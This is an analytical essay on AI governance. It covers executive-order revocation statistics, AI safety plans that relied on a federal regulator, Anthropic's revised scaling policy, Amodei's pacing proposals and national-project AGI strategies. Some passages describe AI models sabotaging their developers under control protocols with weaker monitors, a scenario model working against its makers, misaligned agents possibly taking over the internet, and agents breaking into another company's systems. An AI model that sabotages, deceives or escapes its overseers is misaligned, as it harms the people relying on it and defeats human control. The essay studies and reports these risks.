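Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to executive orders between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates how each factor changes the risk of revocation in a given year, and it can include orders that are still in force. Thrower explained how long orders lasted by features fixed at signing and by the changing political climate. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, Thrower found that orders lasted longer if they rested on a statute, concerned foreign policy or dated from a time of division between the president and Congress. Biden's AI order had some of this protection, since Republicans held the House when he signed it and its main duty rested on a statute, but Trump revoked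 it on the first day of his second term.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked Thrower's data and extended them to early 2021. Of roughly 6,500 orders, presidents had revoked about 1,600. The original study had credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left the main results much the same, but adding or dropping control variables could reverse almost any effect. The most dependable finding was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. A single 1986 order also distorts the numbers, because Ronald Reagan used it to revoke more than 360 orders, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. His White House called them all obsolete or inactive.

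Lowande and Poznansky then asked whether an order was undone during the next presidential term. The shares below are converted from the coefficients they published for a model without control variables. The shares apply to orders that a president issued while his own party controlled Congress and whose effects a successor could easily reverse.

| Next presidential term | One party holds the White House and Congress | Divided government |
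|---|---|---|
| Same party keeps the White House | 8% revoked | 15% revoked |
| Opposing party takes the White House | 28% revoked | 19% revoked |

An executive order is most likely to be revoked when an opposing president takes office with a friendly Congress, as President Trump did in 2025. Orders issued under divided government, which is closer to the Biden case, were revoked about 20% of the time in that situation.

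*Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 orders issued from 1955 to 2013, excluding ceremonial ones such as those creating new medals. Presidents revoked 972, or 33%, and substantially amended 330. The average order had a 1.1% chance of being revoked in any one year. Presidents were much less likely to revoke orders under divided government and when the public disapproved of them. A rise in disapproval from 28% to 46% cut the odds of revocation by 83%.

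An older count, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) by James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, found far fewer reversals. Of the 4,244 orders it examined from Truman to Obama, successors had reversed only 508, or 12%. Presidents reversed almost as many orders a year without a change of party (7.1) as after one (7.8). The count must leave out most of Reagan's 1986 sweep, because no president in it reversed more than 64 orders. It also covers mainly routine administrative orders, which neither party has much reason to reverse. Pfiffner and Lee point out that the few orders that set policy keep changing. For example, five presidents after Nixon issued new orders on government secrecy, usually reversing the direction of the previous one.

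All of this evidence predates 2025. No president in Pfiffner and Lee's count reversed more than eight orders in his first 30 days or 22 in his first 60. President Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda on his first day. Rudalevige sees this as ordinary practice on a new scale, noting that Biden revoked dozens of Trump's orders in 2021. The historical shares probably understate the risk that an opposing president will now revoke an order he or she dislikes.

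Looser AI policies may leave more lasting results than strict ones. Lowande and Poznansky separate orders whose effects a successor can easily undo, such as creating a task force, from orders that transfer land, block property or otherwise change conditions on the ground. In the worst case in the table above, the share revoked falls from 28% to 14% for the second group, probably because revoking those orders achieves less. Most AI safety measures fall in the first group. A reporting requirement ends with the order that imposed it, but chips that an American company has shipped to China stay there even if a more cautious president stops new sales.

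### A plan that needs twenty years

If each opposing president independently revokes a measure with probability p, the measure survives k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. k counts only the changes of party that bring an opponent to power, because a change back returns the measure's supporters to office.

Twenty years include five presidential elections. If three of them change the party in the White House, opponents of a measure signed by one party take office at the first and third changes, so k is 2. It could be 3 if one of the friendly successors also wanted to revoke the measure. The inputs below are illustrative. Only the first value of p, 28% for an opponent with a friendly Congress, comes from historical data.

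| Chance that each opponent revokes the measure (p) | Survives one | Survives two | Survives three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Even at the historical rate of 28%, a plan that rests on one order has about an even chance of keeping it for twenty years. For the order to have an 80% chance of surviving two opposing presidents, p, the chance that each one revokes it, would have to be no more than about 11%. The 1.1% annual risk from *Between Two Fires* implies an 80% chance of survival over twenty years, but it averages in thousands of orders that few people cared about, and presidents now campaign on AI policy. One revoked order is not enough to estimate p, but 50% seems a more reasonable guess than 28% for a rule that binds frontier developers.

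The formula does not reflect that a measure which survives its first opponent probably has a better chance with the next, because companies, staff and members of Congress have adapted to it. But p covers only formal revocation, and a president can drop a policy without waiting for an election, as the Trump administration did in 2025 with its own limits on Nvidia's H20 chip.

Most plans also need more than one measure. If a plan needed three executive orders, each with a 52% chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, all three would survive only 14% of the time. The actual chance is higher because a president who revokes 78 directives in one document will probably revoke all three or none. For the same reason, a second executive order is a poor backup for the first, and a backup has to depend on somebody other than the president.

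### More durable forms

| Form | Speed | Reach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days or weeks | Federal agencies, and companies where a statute allows | A president's signature |
| Federal statute | Usually years | Every company in the country; can override state law | A new act or a court ruling, though presidents may not enforce it |
| State law | Months to a few years | Companies that do business in the state | The state legislature, a court or federal preemption |
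| Treaty | Years, plus two-thirds of the Senate | Every country that joins | Withdrawal by a member |
| Company contract or agreement | Weeks | Companies that sign | Its own terms, or either side losing interest |

State law has performed best so far. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, and the law has remained in force despite the White House's threats. But states are also the easiest regulators for companies to pressure. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law in two weeks while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the law in court. States also cannot control exports or share classified tests with developers, so a plan that needs either has to involve the federal government.

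Treaties are easier to leave than to join. The Constitution sets no procedure for withdrawal, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. A halt based only on a treaty would therefore depend on each new president. Congress could reduce this risk by passing a statute that applied the treaty's limits to American companies, because the statute would remain law after a withdrawal unless its text provided otherwise.

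A federal purchasing contract is a stronger agreement than the September accord because it creates a right to sue. Presidents have long used such contracts to make policy. Rudalevige traces the practice back to 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in war-related workplaces. Later administrations extended these protections for decades before President Trump used contracts to oppose diversity programs. The government could require safety tests from every company that sells it an AI model, and the largest developers would have good reason to accept. But a new administration could leave the requirement out of the next contract, and a developer could avoid it by giving up federal sales.

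### The case for quick orders

Defenders of executive orders can cite June 2026 as evidence that orders work faster than legislation. President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He signed the narrower one twelve days later, and agencies finished the testing framework about two months after the signing. House members released their draft of the Great American AI Act two days after the signing, but six months later Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI. Models that could break into hospital systems were already in use, so a temporary measure in June was worth more than a permanent one some years later. The Commerce Department also acted quickly under the Biden order, sending developers its mandatory survey 88 days after that order was signed.

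An order can also start practices that continue after it is revoked. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), advised clients that taking part in the voluntary testing might become an industry norm. If it does, developers could keep submitting models after a later president revokes the order, much as Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the institute in 2025.

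A president can issue an executive order quickly, but can weaken it just as easily. The postponement in May reportedly followed calls to the president from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Lobbyists can also weaken a bill, but they have to persuade a committee or a majority, and much of that happens in public.

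A stronger objection to relying on Congress is that presidents can ignore statutes. Congress passed a ban on TikTok by wide margins and the Supreme Court upheld it, but in 2025 President Trump repeatedly ordered the attorney general not to enforce it. The administration also froze money that Congress had appropriated. By June 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, had almost 40 open investigations into whether the government was unlawfully withholding funds. A president could weaken an AI regulator in the same way, by leaving the FRONTIER Act's under secretary unappointed or delaying the office's funding, without any change to the law. The institute already went months without a permanent head in 2026.

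A president can decline to enforce a statute, which reduces its advantage over an executive order but does not remove it. The statute stays on the books, so the next president can apply it without asking Congress, and companies that break it in the meantime run a legal risk. That risk depends on who can sue. If only the federal government can, a hostile president can leave the law unenforced for four or eight years. SB 53 is safer in this respect because California's attorney general enforces it and does not answer to the White House. The FRONTIER Act would be less secure than SB 53 because the federal government could pause the states' cases.

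## Plans that needed a federal regulator, and how their authors responded

Five transition plans published between April and October 2024 assumed that the US government would bind frontier developers by law, or at least make the hardest decisions for them. This was reasonable in 2024, when Biden's executive order on AI was in force and the AI Safety Institute was signing its first agreements with developers.

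### What the plans asked of Washington

Anthropic wanted to try the rules out on itself first. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whenever a model reached a defined level of ability. ASL-3, for instance, applies to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because nobody yet knew what safeguards stronger models would need.

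Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months and described developers' own safety policies as "a prototype" for regulation. It proposed a law requiring frontier developers to publish these policies and the results of their risk tests, with some way to check that what they published was true. Anthropic considered publication insufficient because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices", so a regulator might also name the dangers each policy had to address or set a standard for the policies to meet. Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state law as a "backstop".

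The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law. The state backstop worked in part, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish their safety policies. But SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its policy should be, the weakness Anthropic had pointed out.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the testing organization METR design these policies, described the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a dangerous capability, its developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. But a developer that stops to build safeguards loses ground to competitors that do not. METR's 2023 template therefore let a company continue in some circumstances if its rivals' models posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including "advocating intensively for regulatory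 action". The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Readers still disagree about how much the plan in Karnofsky's 2024 paper relied on government. In 2026, in the comments on his LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argued that Karnofsky had expected change to come through policy, and another pointed to the paper's promise to delay models. The paper supports both readings, since Karnofsky also warned in it that voluntary commitments and even regulation "could be too hard to enforce across the board". The plan needed the federal government to set a common rule for all developers, and Congress has not passed one.

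Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues called for much stronger powers in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, May 2024). For exceptionally capable future systems, they argued, governments must be prepared to "license their development" and to halt it if a model showed worrying abilities. They saw companies' if-then commitments as a stopgap "until regulations are complete". No federal agency has gained a licensing power, and President Trump's June 2026 order on testing expressly disclaimed one. They also called for well-funded expert institutions, but the institute remains small.

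*The Checklist*, a September 2024 personal essay by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, asked for less government action than the other plans but assumed there would be more of it. It describes what the company would have to get right as AI approaches and then passes human ability, but lists no tasks for the last stage, when models are broadly superhuman. Bowman assumed that governments would by then be heavily invested in the outcome, "largely foreclosing the need for us to make major decisions on our own". The federal government has since become heavily invested as a customer and promoter of AI, and in June 2026 it forced an Anthropic model offline. But the September 2026 accord left the main decisions about safety with the companies and their boards.

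In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model statute called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal regulator, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. Developers of the most capable systems would have needed a permit, and the agency could have stopped their work in an emergency. Congress did not take up the statute, and the group closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 includes a similar emergency power but does not require permits.

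### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it could not make its models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends to the industry is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, full logs of its critical development work, and published risk reports with outside review. Its far more demanding recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a major state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to advance such recommendations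 but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept this structure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April.

Federal inaction was one reason for the change, though accounts published on the same day give it different weight. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) names "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three causes, along with the ambiguity of its capability thresholds and the difficulty of building the strongest safeguards alone. The policy's introduction cites a collective action problem and does not mention Washington. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, published a longer account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He puts design flaws first and denies that poor prospects for regulation prompted the change, because he had known for some time that those prospects were poor.

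One of these flaws appeared in biology. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that a model's biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position has reason to be careful but little evidence to persuade a skeptical senator.

The old policy could also distort Anthropic's own judgment. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause alone, potentially for years. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The policy also required some safeguards that Anthropic could not achieve. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security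 strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

A federal law binding every developer would have removed the collective action problem, since rivals would have had to stop too. It might also have brought government help with security, but it would not have made the biology results clearer. Washington's inaction therefore explains why Anthropic gave up the implied promise to pause, but the company would have needed to rewrite its thresholds even with such a law.

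*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not keep, but raises the concern that others will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then. OpenAI had already loosened its version in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

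### Planning by level of political will

Karnofsky had already allowed for an unhelpful government in 2023. He recalls hoping then that company policies would become the minimum standard for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, "these might be the best we could get". Two researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, developed this idea into separate plans for different levels of political will.

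Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, published *Ten people on the inside* in late January 2025, shortly after the Biden order was revoked. He describes three kinds of developer. A very careful one proceeds only when it can show that the risk is low. A rushed but reasonable one cares about the risk but accepts a good deal of it because competitors are close behind. In the third, management is mostly indifferent and perhaps ten employees are worried. Those ten cannot delay a launch, so they need measures that take few resources and little work from their colleagues, such as software that monitors AI agents inside the company and flags suspicious actions.

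Ryan Greenblatt extended the scale beyond the company in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | Around ten years |
| B | The US government treats buying lead time for American companies as a top security priority, not necessarily because of misalignment | One to three years |
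| C | Little useful help from government, but the leading company will spend much of its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | Leading companies care little, and a small group of employees does | Almost none |

Each step down the table changes which research is worth doing. Under Plan A, a research program that takes eight years can still be useful, and negotiators need ways to verify that other countries are complying. Under Plan D, a method is useless unless a handful of people can install it quickly without slowing their employer down. Greenblatt thought the lower rows were much more likely than the top one.

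On this scale, Anthropic's behavior in late 2026 looks like a small version of Plan C. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January at the earliest. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Amodei's observation that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can delay only by the length of its lead, and a six-week delay is shorter than the shortest period in Greenblatt's range.

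Planning this way protects researchers from depending on a law that may never come. The drawback is that experts' requests partly shape political will, and if they all prepare for Plan D, politicians will hear less about Plan A. Political will can also change quickly. Anyone who settled on a plan in February 2026 would have missed the change in Washington that followed that spring's hacking models.

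### State law and private auditors

Other authors continued to want a regulator but looked for one outside the federal government. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before it became law. The company still preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It later supported the New York and Illinois laws.

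These laws mainly cover what companies were already doing. Karnofsky thinks this is generally true of regulation in the current political environment. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it far easier to require what developers already do. He notes that no regulation has come close to demanding specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause in set circumstances. If he is right, a company that tries out a difficult safeguard makes it easier for a legislature to impose that safeguard on its rivals.

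Dean Ball, later the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, proposed moving the work to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in spring 2025, describes a system in which the government would authorize and oversee private organizations, which would certify developers who choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability for harm caused by customers misusing their models.

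The bargain gives companies a reason to accept scrutiny voluntarily, and private experts can revise a standard faster than an agency can revise a regulation. But a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, unless the government was willing to withdraw authorization from bad ones. Injured people would also lose some of their ability to sue, which is the only pressure on developers that doesn't depend on officials being willing to act. Ball's plan requires less from government than a licensing agency would, but a legislature would still have to create the liability protection.

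Amodei accepts only half of this idea. In June 2026 he proposed that either an agency or private organizations "authorized and inspected by the government" could test frontier models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that compliance with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives do not line up. A company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, which would not cover the worst outcomes considered in these plans.

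### What the pacing essays ask of government

Amodei still wanted a federal regulator, and over 2026 he asked for an increasingly strong one. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published in June, compares frontier models to airplanes and uses the Federal Aviation Administration as its example. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism, a real concern in the month of the action against Anthropic's model.

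Amodei also explains in the June essay why he had not asked for this sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore concluded that transparency was the right approach until the evidence was clearer. This account somewhat simplifies the history. In October 2024 the company had warned that transparency alone would let developers declare weak practices, and had suggested that regulators set a standard. It asked for less when Washington turned against regulation, and for more again when the mood changed. Amodei partly acknowledges this, writing that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible".

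Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He called for slower progress because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He proposed three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian countries, which is a matter for national governments.

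Several rival executives backed the proposal within hours, according to Parekh, but Washington called it a hoax. About two weeks later, six companies signed the September accord, which Amodei considers a step in the same direction.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule for pacing the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the details. Companies would have to assess a model when they begin to train it or use it internally, because a model can escape or be stolen before any release. The government could stop a training run or a launch through a defined administrative process. For pacing, Amodei prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards,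 because a cap on computing power would slow companies down without rewarding safer models. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed.

Parekh considers this "close to a license to train". If so, the head of Anthropic now wants the government to have a power much like the one Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues asked for in 2024, and far beyond what his own company proposed that year. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

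Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the speed limit it proposes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen its own wait over time. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is a rough measure of how much restraint a company will show when it cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

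Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the call to slow the race came from Anthropic, which was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees that competition among unregulated companies is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. The objection is stronger against the September essay, whose only immediate step was voluntary, than against the November one, which would give an agency power over Anthropic too. Even then, a rule based on safeguards would favor companies that already have large safety teams. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing at the front, and that the safety standard it invites others to match is "woefully inadequate".

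OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh notes that they gave government no role and proposed no means of enforcement.

### Authors who never relied on a regulator

Some plans lost little in 2025 because they had never depended on federal regulation. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, written before the if-then paper, Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" of useful measures to a plan in which every step must succeed. He sees a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the field working on the problem hardly grows. He thinks regulation would improve those odds but does not treat it as a requirement.

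*AI Control*, a 2023 paper by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, assumes that a capable model may be trying to sabotage its developer and looks for ways to use it safely anyway. In the experiments, a strong model that the researchers did not trust wrote programs, and a weaker model that they did trust rated how suspicious each one was. People had little time for review, so they checked only the most suspicious programs. A company can adopt this procedure without anyone's permission.

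The approach has limits that a regulator would ease. A weaker model may stop being a useful monitor once the model it monitors becomes much more capable. Companies are also not required to adopt the procedure, and the one that most needs it may be the least interested. Shlegeris's ten employees can install cheap monitoring at their own company, but they cannot make other companies do so.

### Which premises were false and which were early

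None of the five plans had led to a federal regulator for frontier AI by December 2026. Each also rested on narrower premises, some of which held up better than others.

| Premise | Plans that relied on it | Evidence by December 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies would become law | Anthropic, Karnofsky | State laws require developers to publish them; Congress has passed nothing | Right, but not in Washington |
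| Capability thresholds would persuade governments to act | Anthropic, Karnofsky | Biology tests stayed ambiguous; hacking ability and real incidents moved officials | False as planned |
| Washington would gain power to audit developers and suspend models | Center for AI Policy; Anthropic in part | Included in the FRONTIER Act, which has not passed | Possibly early |
| Washington would license the strongest models | Bengio and colleagues, Center for AI Policy | The June 2026 order disclaims the power, and the FRONTIER Act omits it | No support yet |
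| Governments would take the major decisions from companies | Bowman | The September accord relies on company boards | False so far |

The judgment in the second row soon became outdated. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that effective government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Within months, the hacking models had pushed the White House toward the June testing order. Washington responded to a dangerous ability, though not because a company had announced that its model had crossed a line.

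Most of the evidence that the third premise was early comes from Republicans and Democrats acting together. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each had sponsors from both parties, only a year after the main federal proposal on frontier AI was to stop states from regulating it. But a bill is weak evidence of a future law, especially under a president who prefers voluntary agreements.

A law can also come too late for a plan that depends on it. In September 2026 Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, which would be between March and September 2027. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2027, outside verification of the largest developers would probably not be mandatory before the end of 2028, though the emergency power to suspend a model might be usable sooner. On Amodei's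 dates, then, assuming a regulator too early could damage a plan as much as assuming one that never comes. Someone who expects such systems in the 2030s has more reason to be patient.

The plans also differed in what they proposed if the federal government refused to act. Anthropic had named the states as a fallback, and Bengio's group had asked companies to make commitments in the meantime. Both approaches had some results, although companies have since loosened some of their commitments. The Center for AI Policy had relied entirely on an act of Congress, and Bowman gave no alternative in case governments left the decisions in the final stage to Anthropic.

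How serious the loss is depends on one's view of AI risk. Karnofsky thinks each additional safeguard lowers the danger somewhat, so state transparency laws and better filters help even without a federal regulator. He contrasts this with the view that disaster is almost certain unless the world adopts much better measures than anyone now plans. People who hold that view, including many advocates of a halt to AI development, see little value in partial success.

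## National-project and democratic-lead strategies compared with the dominance agenda

The strategies that called for the federal government to lead AI development, or at least to keep the United States ahead, seemed to have benefited from the change of government in January 2025, because none of them required Congress to license developers. But they needed a government that would plan, spend and restrain itself as well as compete.

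### What the strategies proposed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, rather than be seized by the state. Their relationship with the government would resemble Boeing's with the Pentagon. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

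Aschenbrenner thought that only a state could protect model weights against the full force of Chinese espionage, because this would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centers. He also thought that no chief executive should command what would become the most powerful weapon in the world. He argued that competing companies would race, while a single project could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when alignment tests are ambiguous and there are new intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. He thought regulators would be too slow for such decisions, though he was not confident that a government project would make them well.

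His essay is mainly a prediction, and he had a financial stake in some of it. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essay.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea a formal recommendation. The first of its 32 proposals was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reports. The program would give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The commission adopted the parts of the idea about racing and funding, but its recommendation set no conditions on safety.

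Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a looser arrangement, an "entente", in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, then offer to share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would have more reason to take the deal than to keep competing. The companies would stay private, and the government would supply chip controls, diplomacy and armed forces.

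In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would fail. They reasoned that a rival would fear both that the United States might lose control of its superintelligence, endangering every country, and that it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", for example by finding every hidden nuclear submarine and mobile launcher. A rival that feared for its survival would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, by quietly corrupting training runs or, in the extreme case, by striking data centers.

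*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends building data centers far from cities, making them more transparent to rivals, and agreeing in advance on how a dispute would escalate. States would still compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armed forces, and would cooperate to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The argument depends on rivals being able to detect a project in time and damage it. A well-hidden project like the one Aschenbrenner described would make both harder, and might frighten rivals into acting earlier.

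*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how a national project might slow down. In one of its two endings, a committee of officials and executives learns that the leading company's newest model is probably working against its makers. The committee restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and returns to older systems whose reasoning people can read. To keep the American lead during the delay, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their chips to the leader, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* explicitly does not recommend this ending, partly because it leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

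### The nearest things to a project

Nothing the administration has announced matches the national project in these texts, though several announcements borrow from it. On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the Biden order, President Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whose cost *Superintelligence Strategy* puts at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $120 billion a year today. But Stargate's money is private, and private companies decide what to train on the machines.

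The Genesis Mission is a public program, but a smaller one. In his November 2025 order, the president called it comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train models for fields such as fusion, materials and biology. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The order aims to speed up science rather than build AGI, and it does not merge the companies' own work.

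The military became a customer of the same developers in the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if it spent all $800 million in one year, that would be less than 1% of a Manhattan Project at today's prices. The contracts gave the Pentagon access to models but no say in how the companies trained them.

The government also began taking stakes in companies, which is unusual in the United States outside a financial crisis. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, worth $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already approved. It agreed to have no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote with the board. The stake supports domestic chipmaking, which fits all of these strategies, but it does not give officials control over AI development.

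### Six points of comparison

| Point | What the strategies wanted | What the administration had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State control of developers | Aschenbrenner: a merged project with a government chain of command. Amodei: private companies in a democratic coalition | Left the companies separate and asked them to police themselves |
| Pooled computing power | Aschenbrenner: every chip available. *AI 2027*: the leader gets its rivals' chips | Connected government supercomputers for science |
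| Protection of model weights | Aschenbrenner: state-run security. Hendrycks and colleagues: stronger protection against theft | Proposed standards for secure data centers, and removed the export control on weights |
| Chips denied to rivals | Amodei: block or delay them. Hendrycks and colleagues: track chips and stop smuggling | Allowed some strong chips to go to China, then restricted remote access |
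| Work with allies | Aschenbrenner and Amodei: a coalition of democracies that shares benefits more widely | Promoted American exports and opposed allies' AI rules |
| Time for safety | Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*: months of the lead | Up to 30 days of voluntary testing for hacking ability |

The administration's policy matches none of the six fully. The largest gap is in the last row, because a lead improves safety only if somebody is willing to use it to slow down, and an administration that sees any slowdown as helping China will not do that. Vice President Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but asked whether China would stop too if the United States paused. The same question is the central problem in *AI 2027*, where the leading company gets chips taken from other American companies so that it has time to wait.

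The administration offered to sell allies packages of American chips and models, but gave them no say over how Washington uses its own. Aschenbrenner had proposed an alliance modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A similar pact on AI would give allies a veto over its use against other countries.

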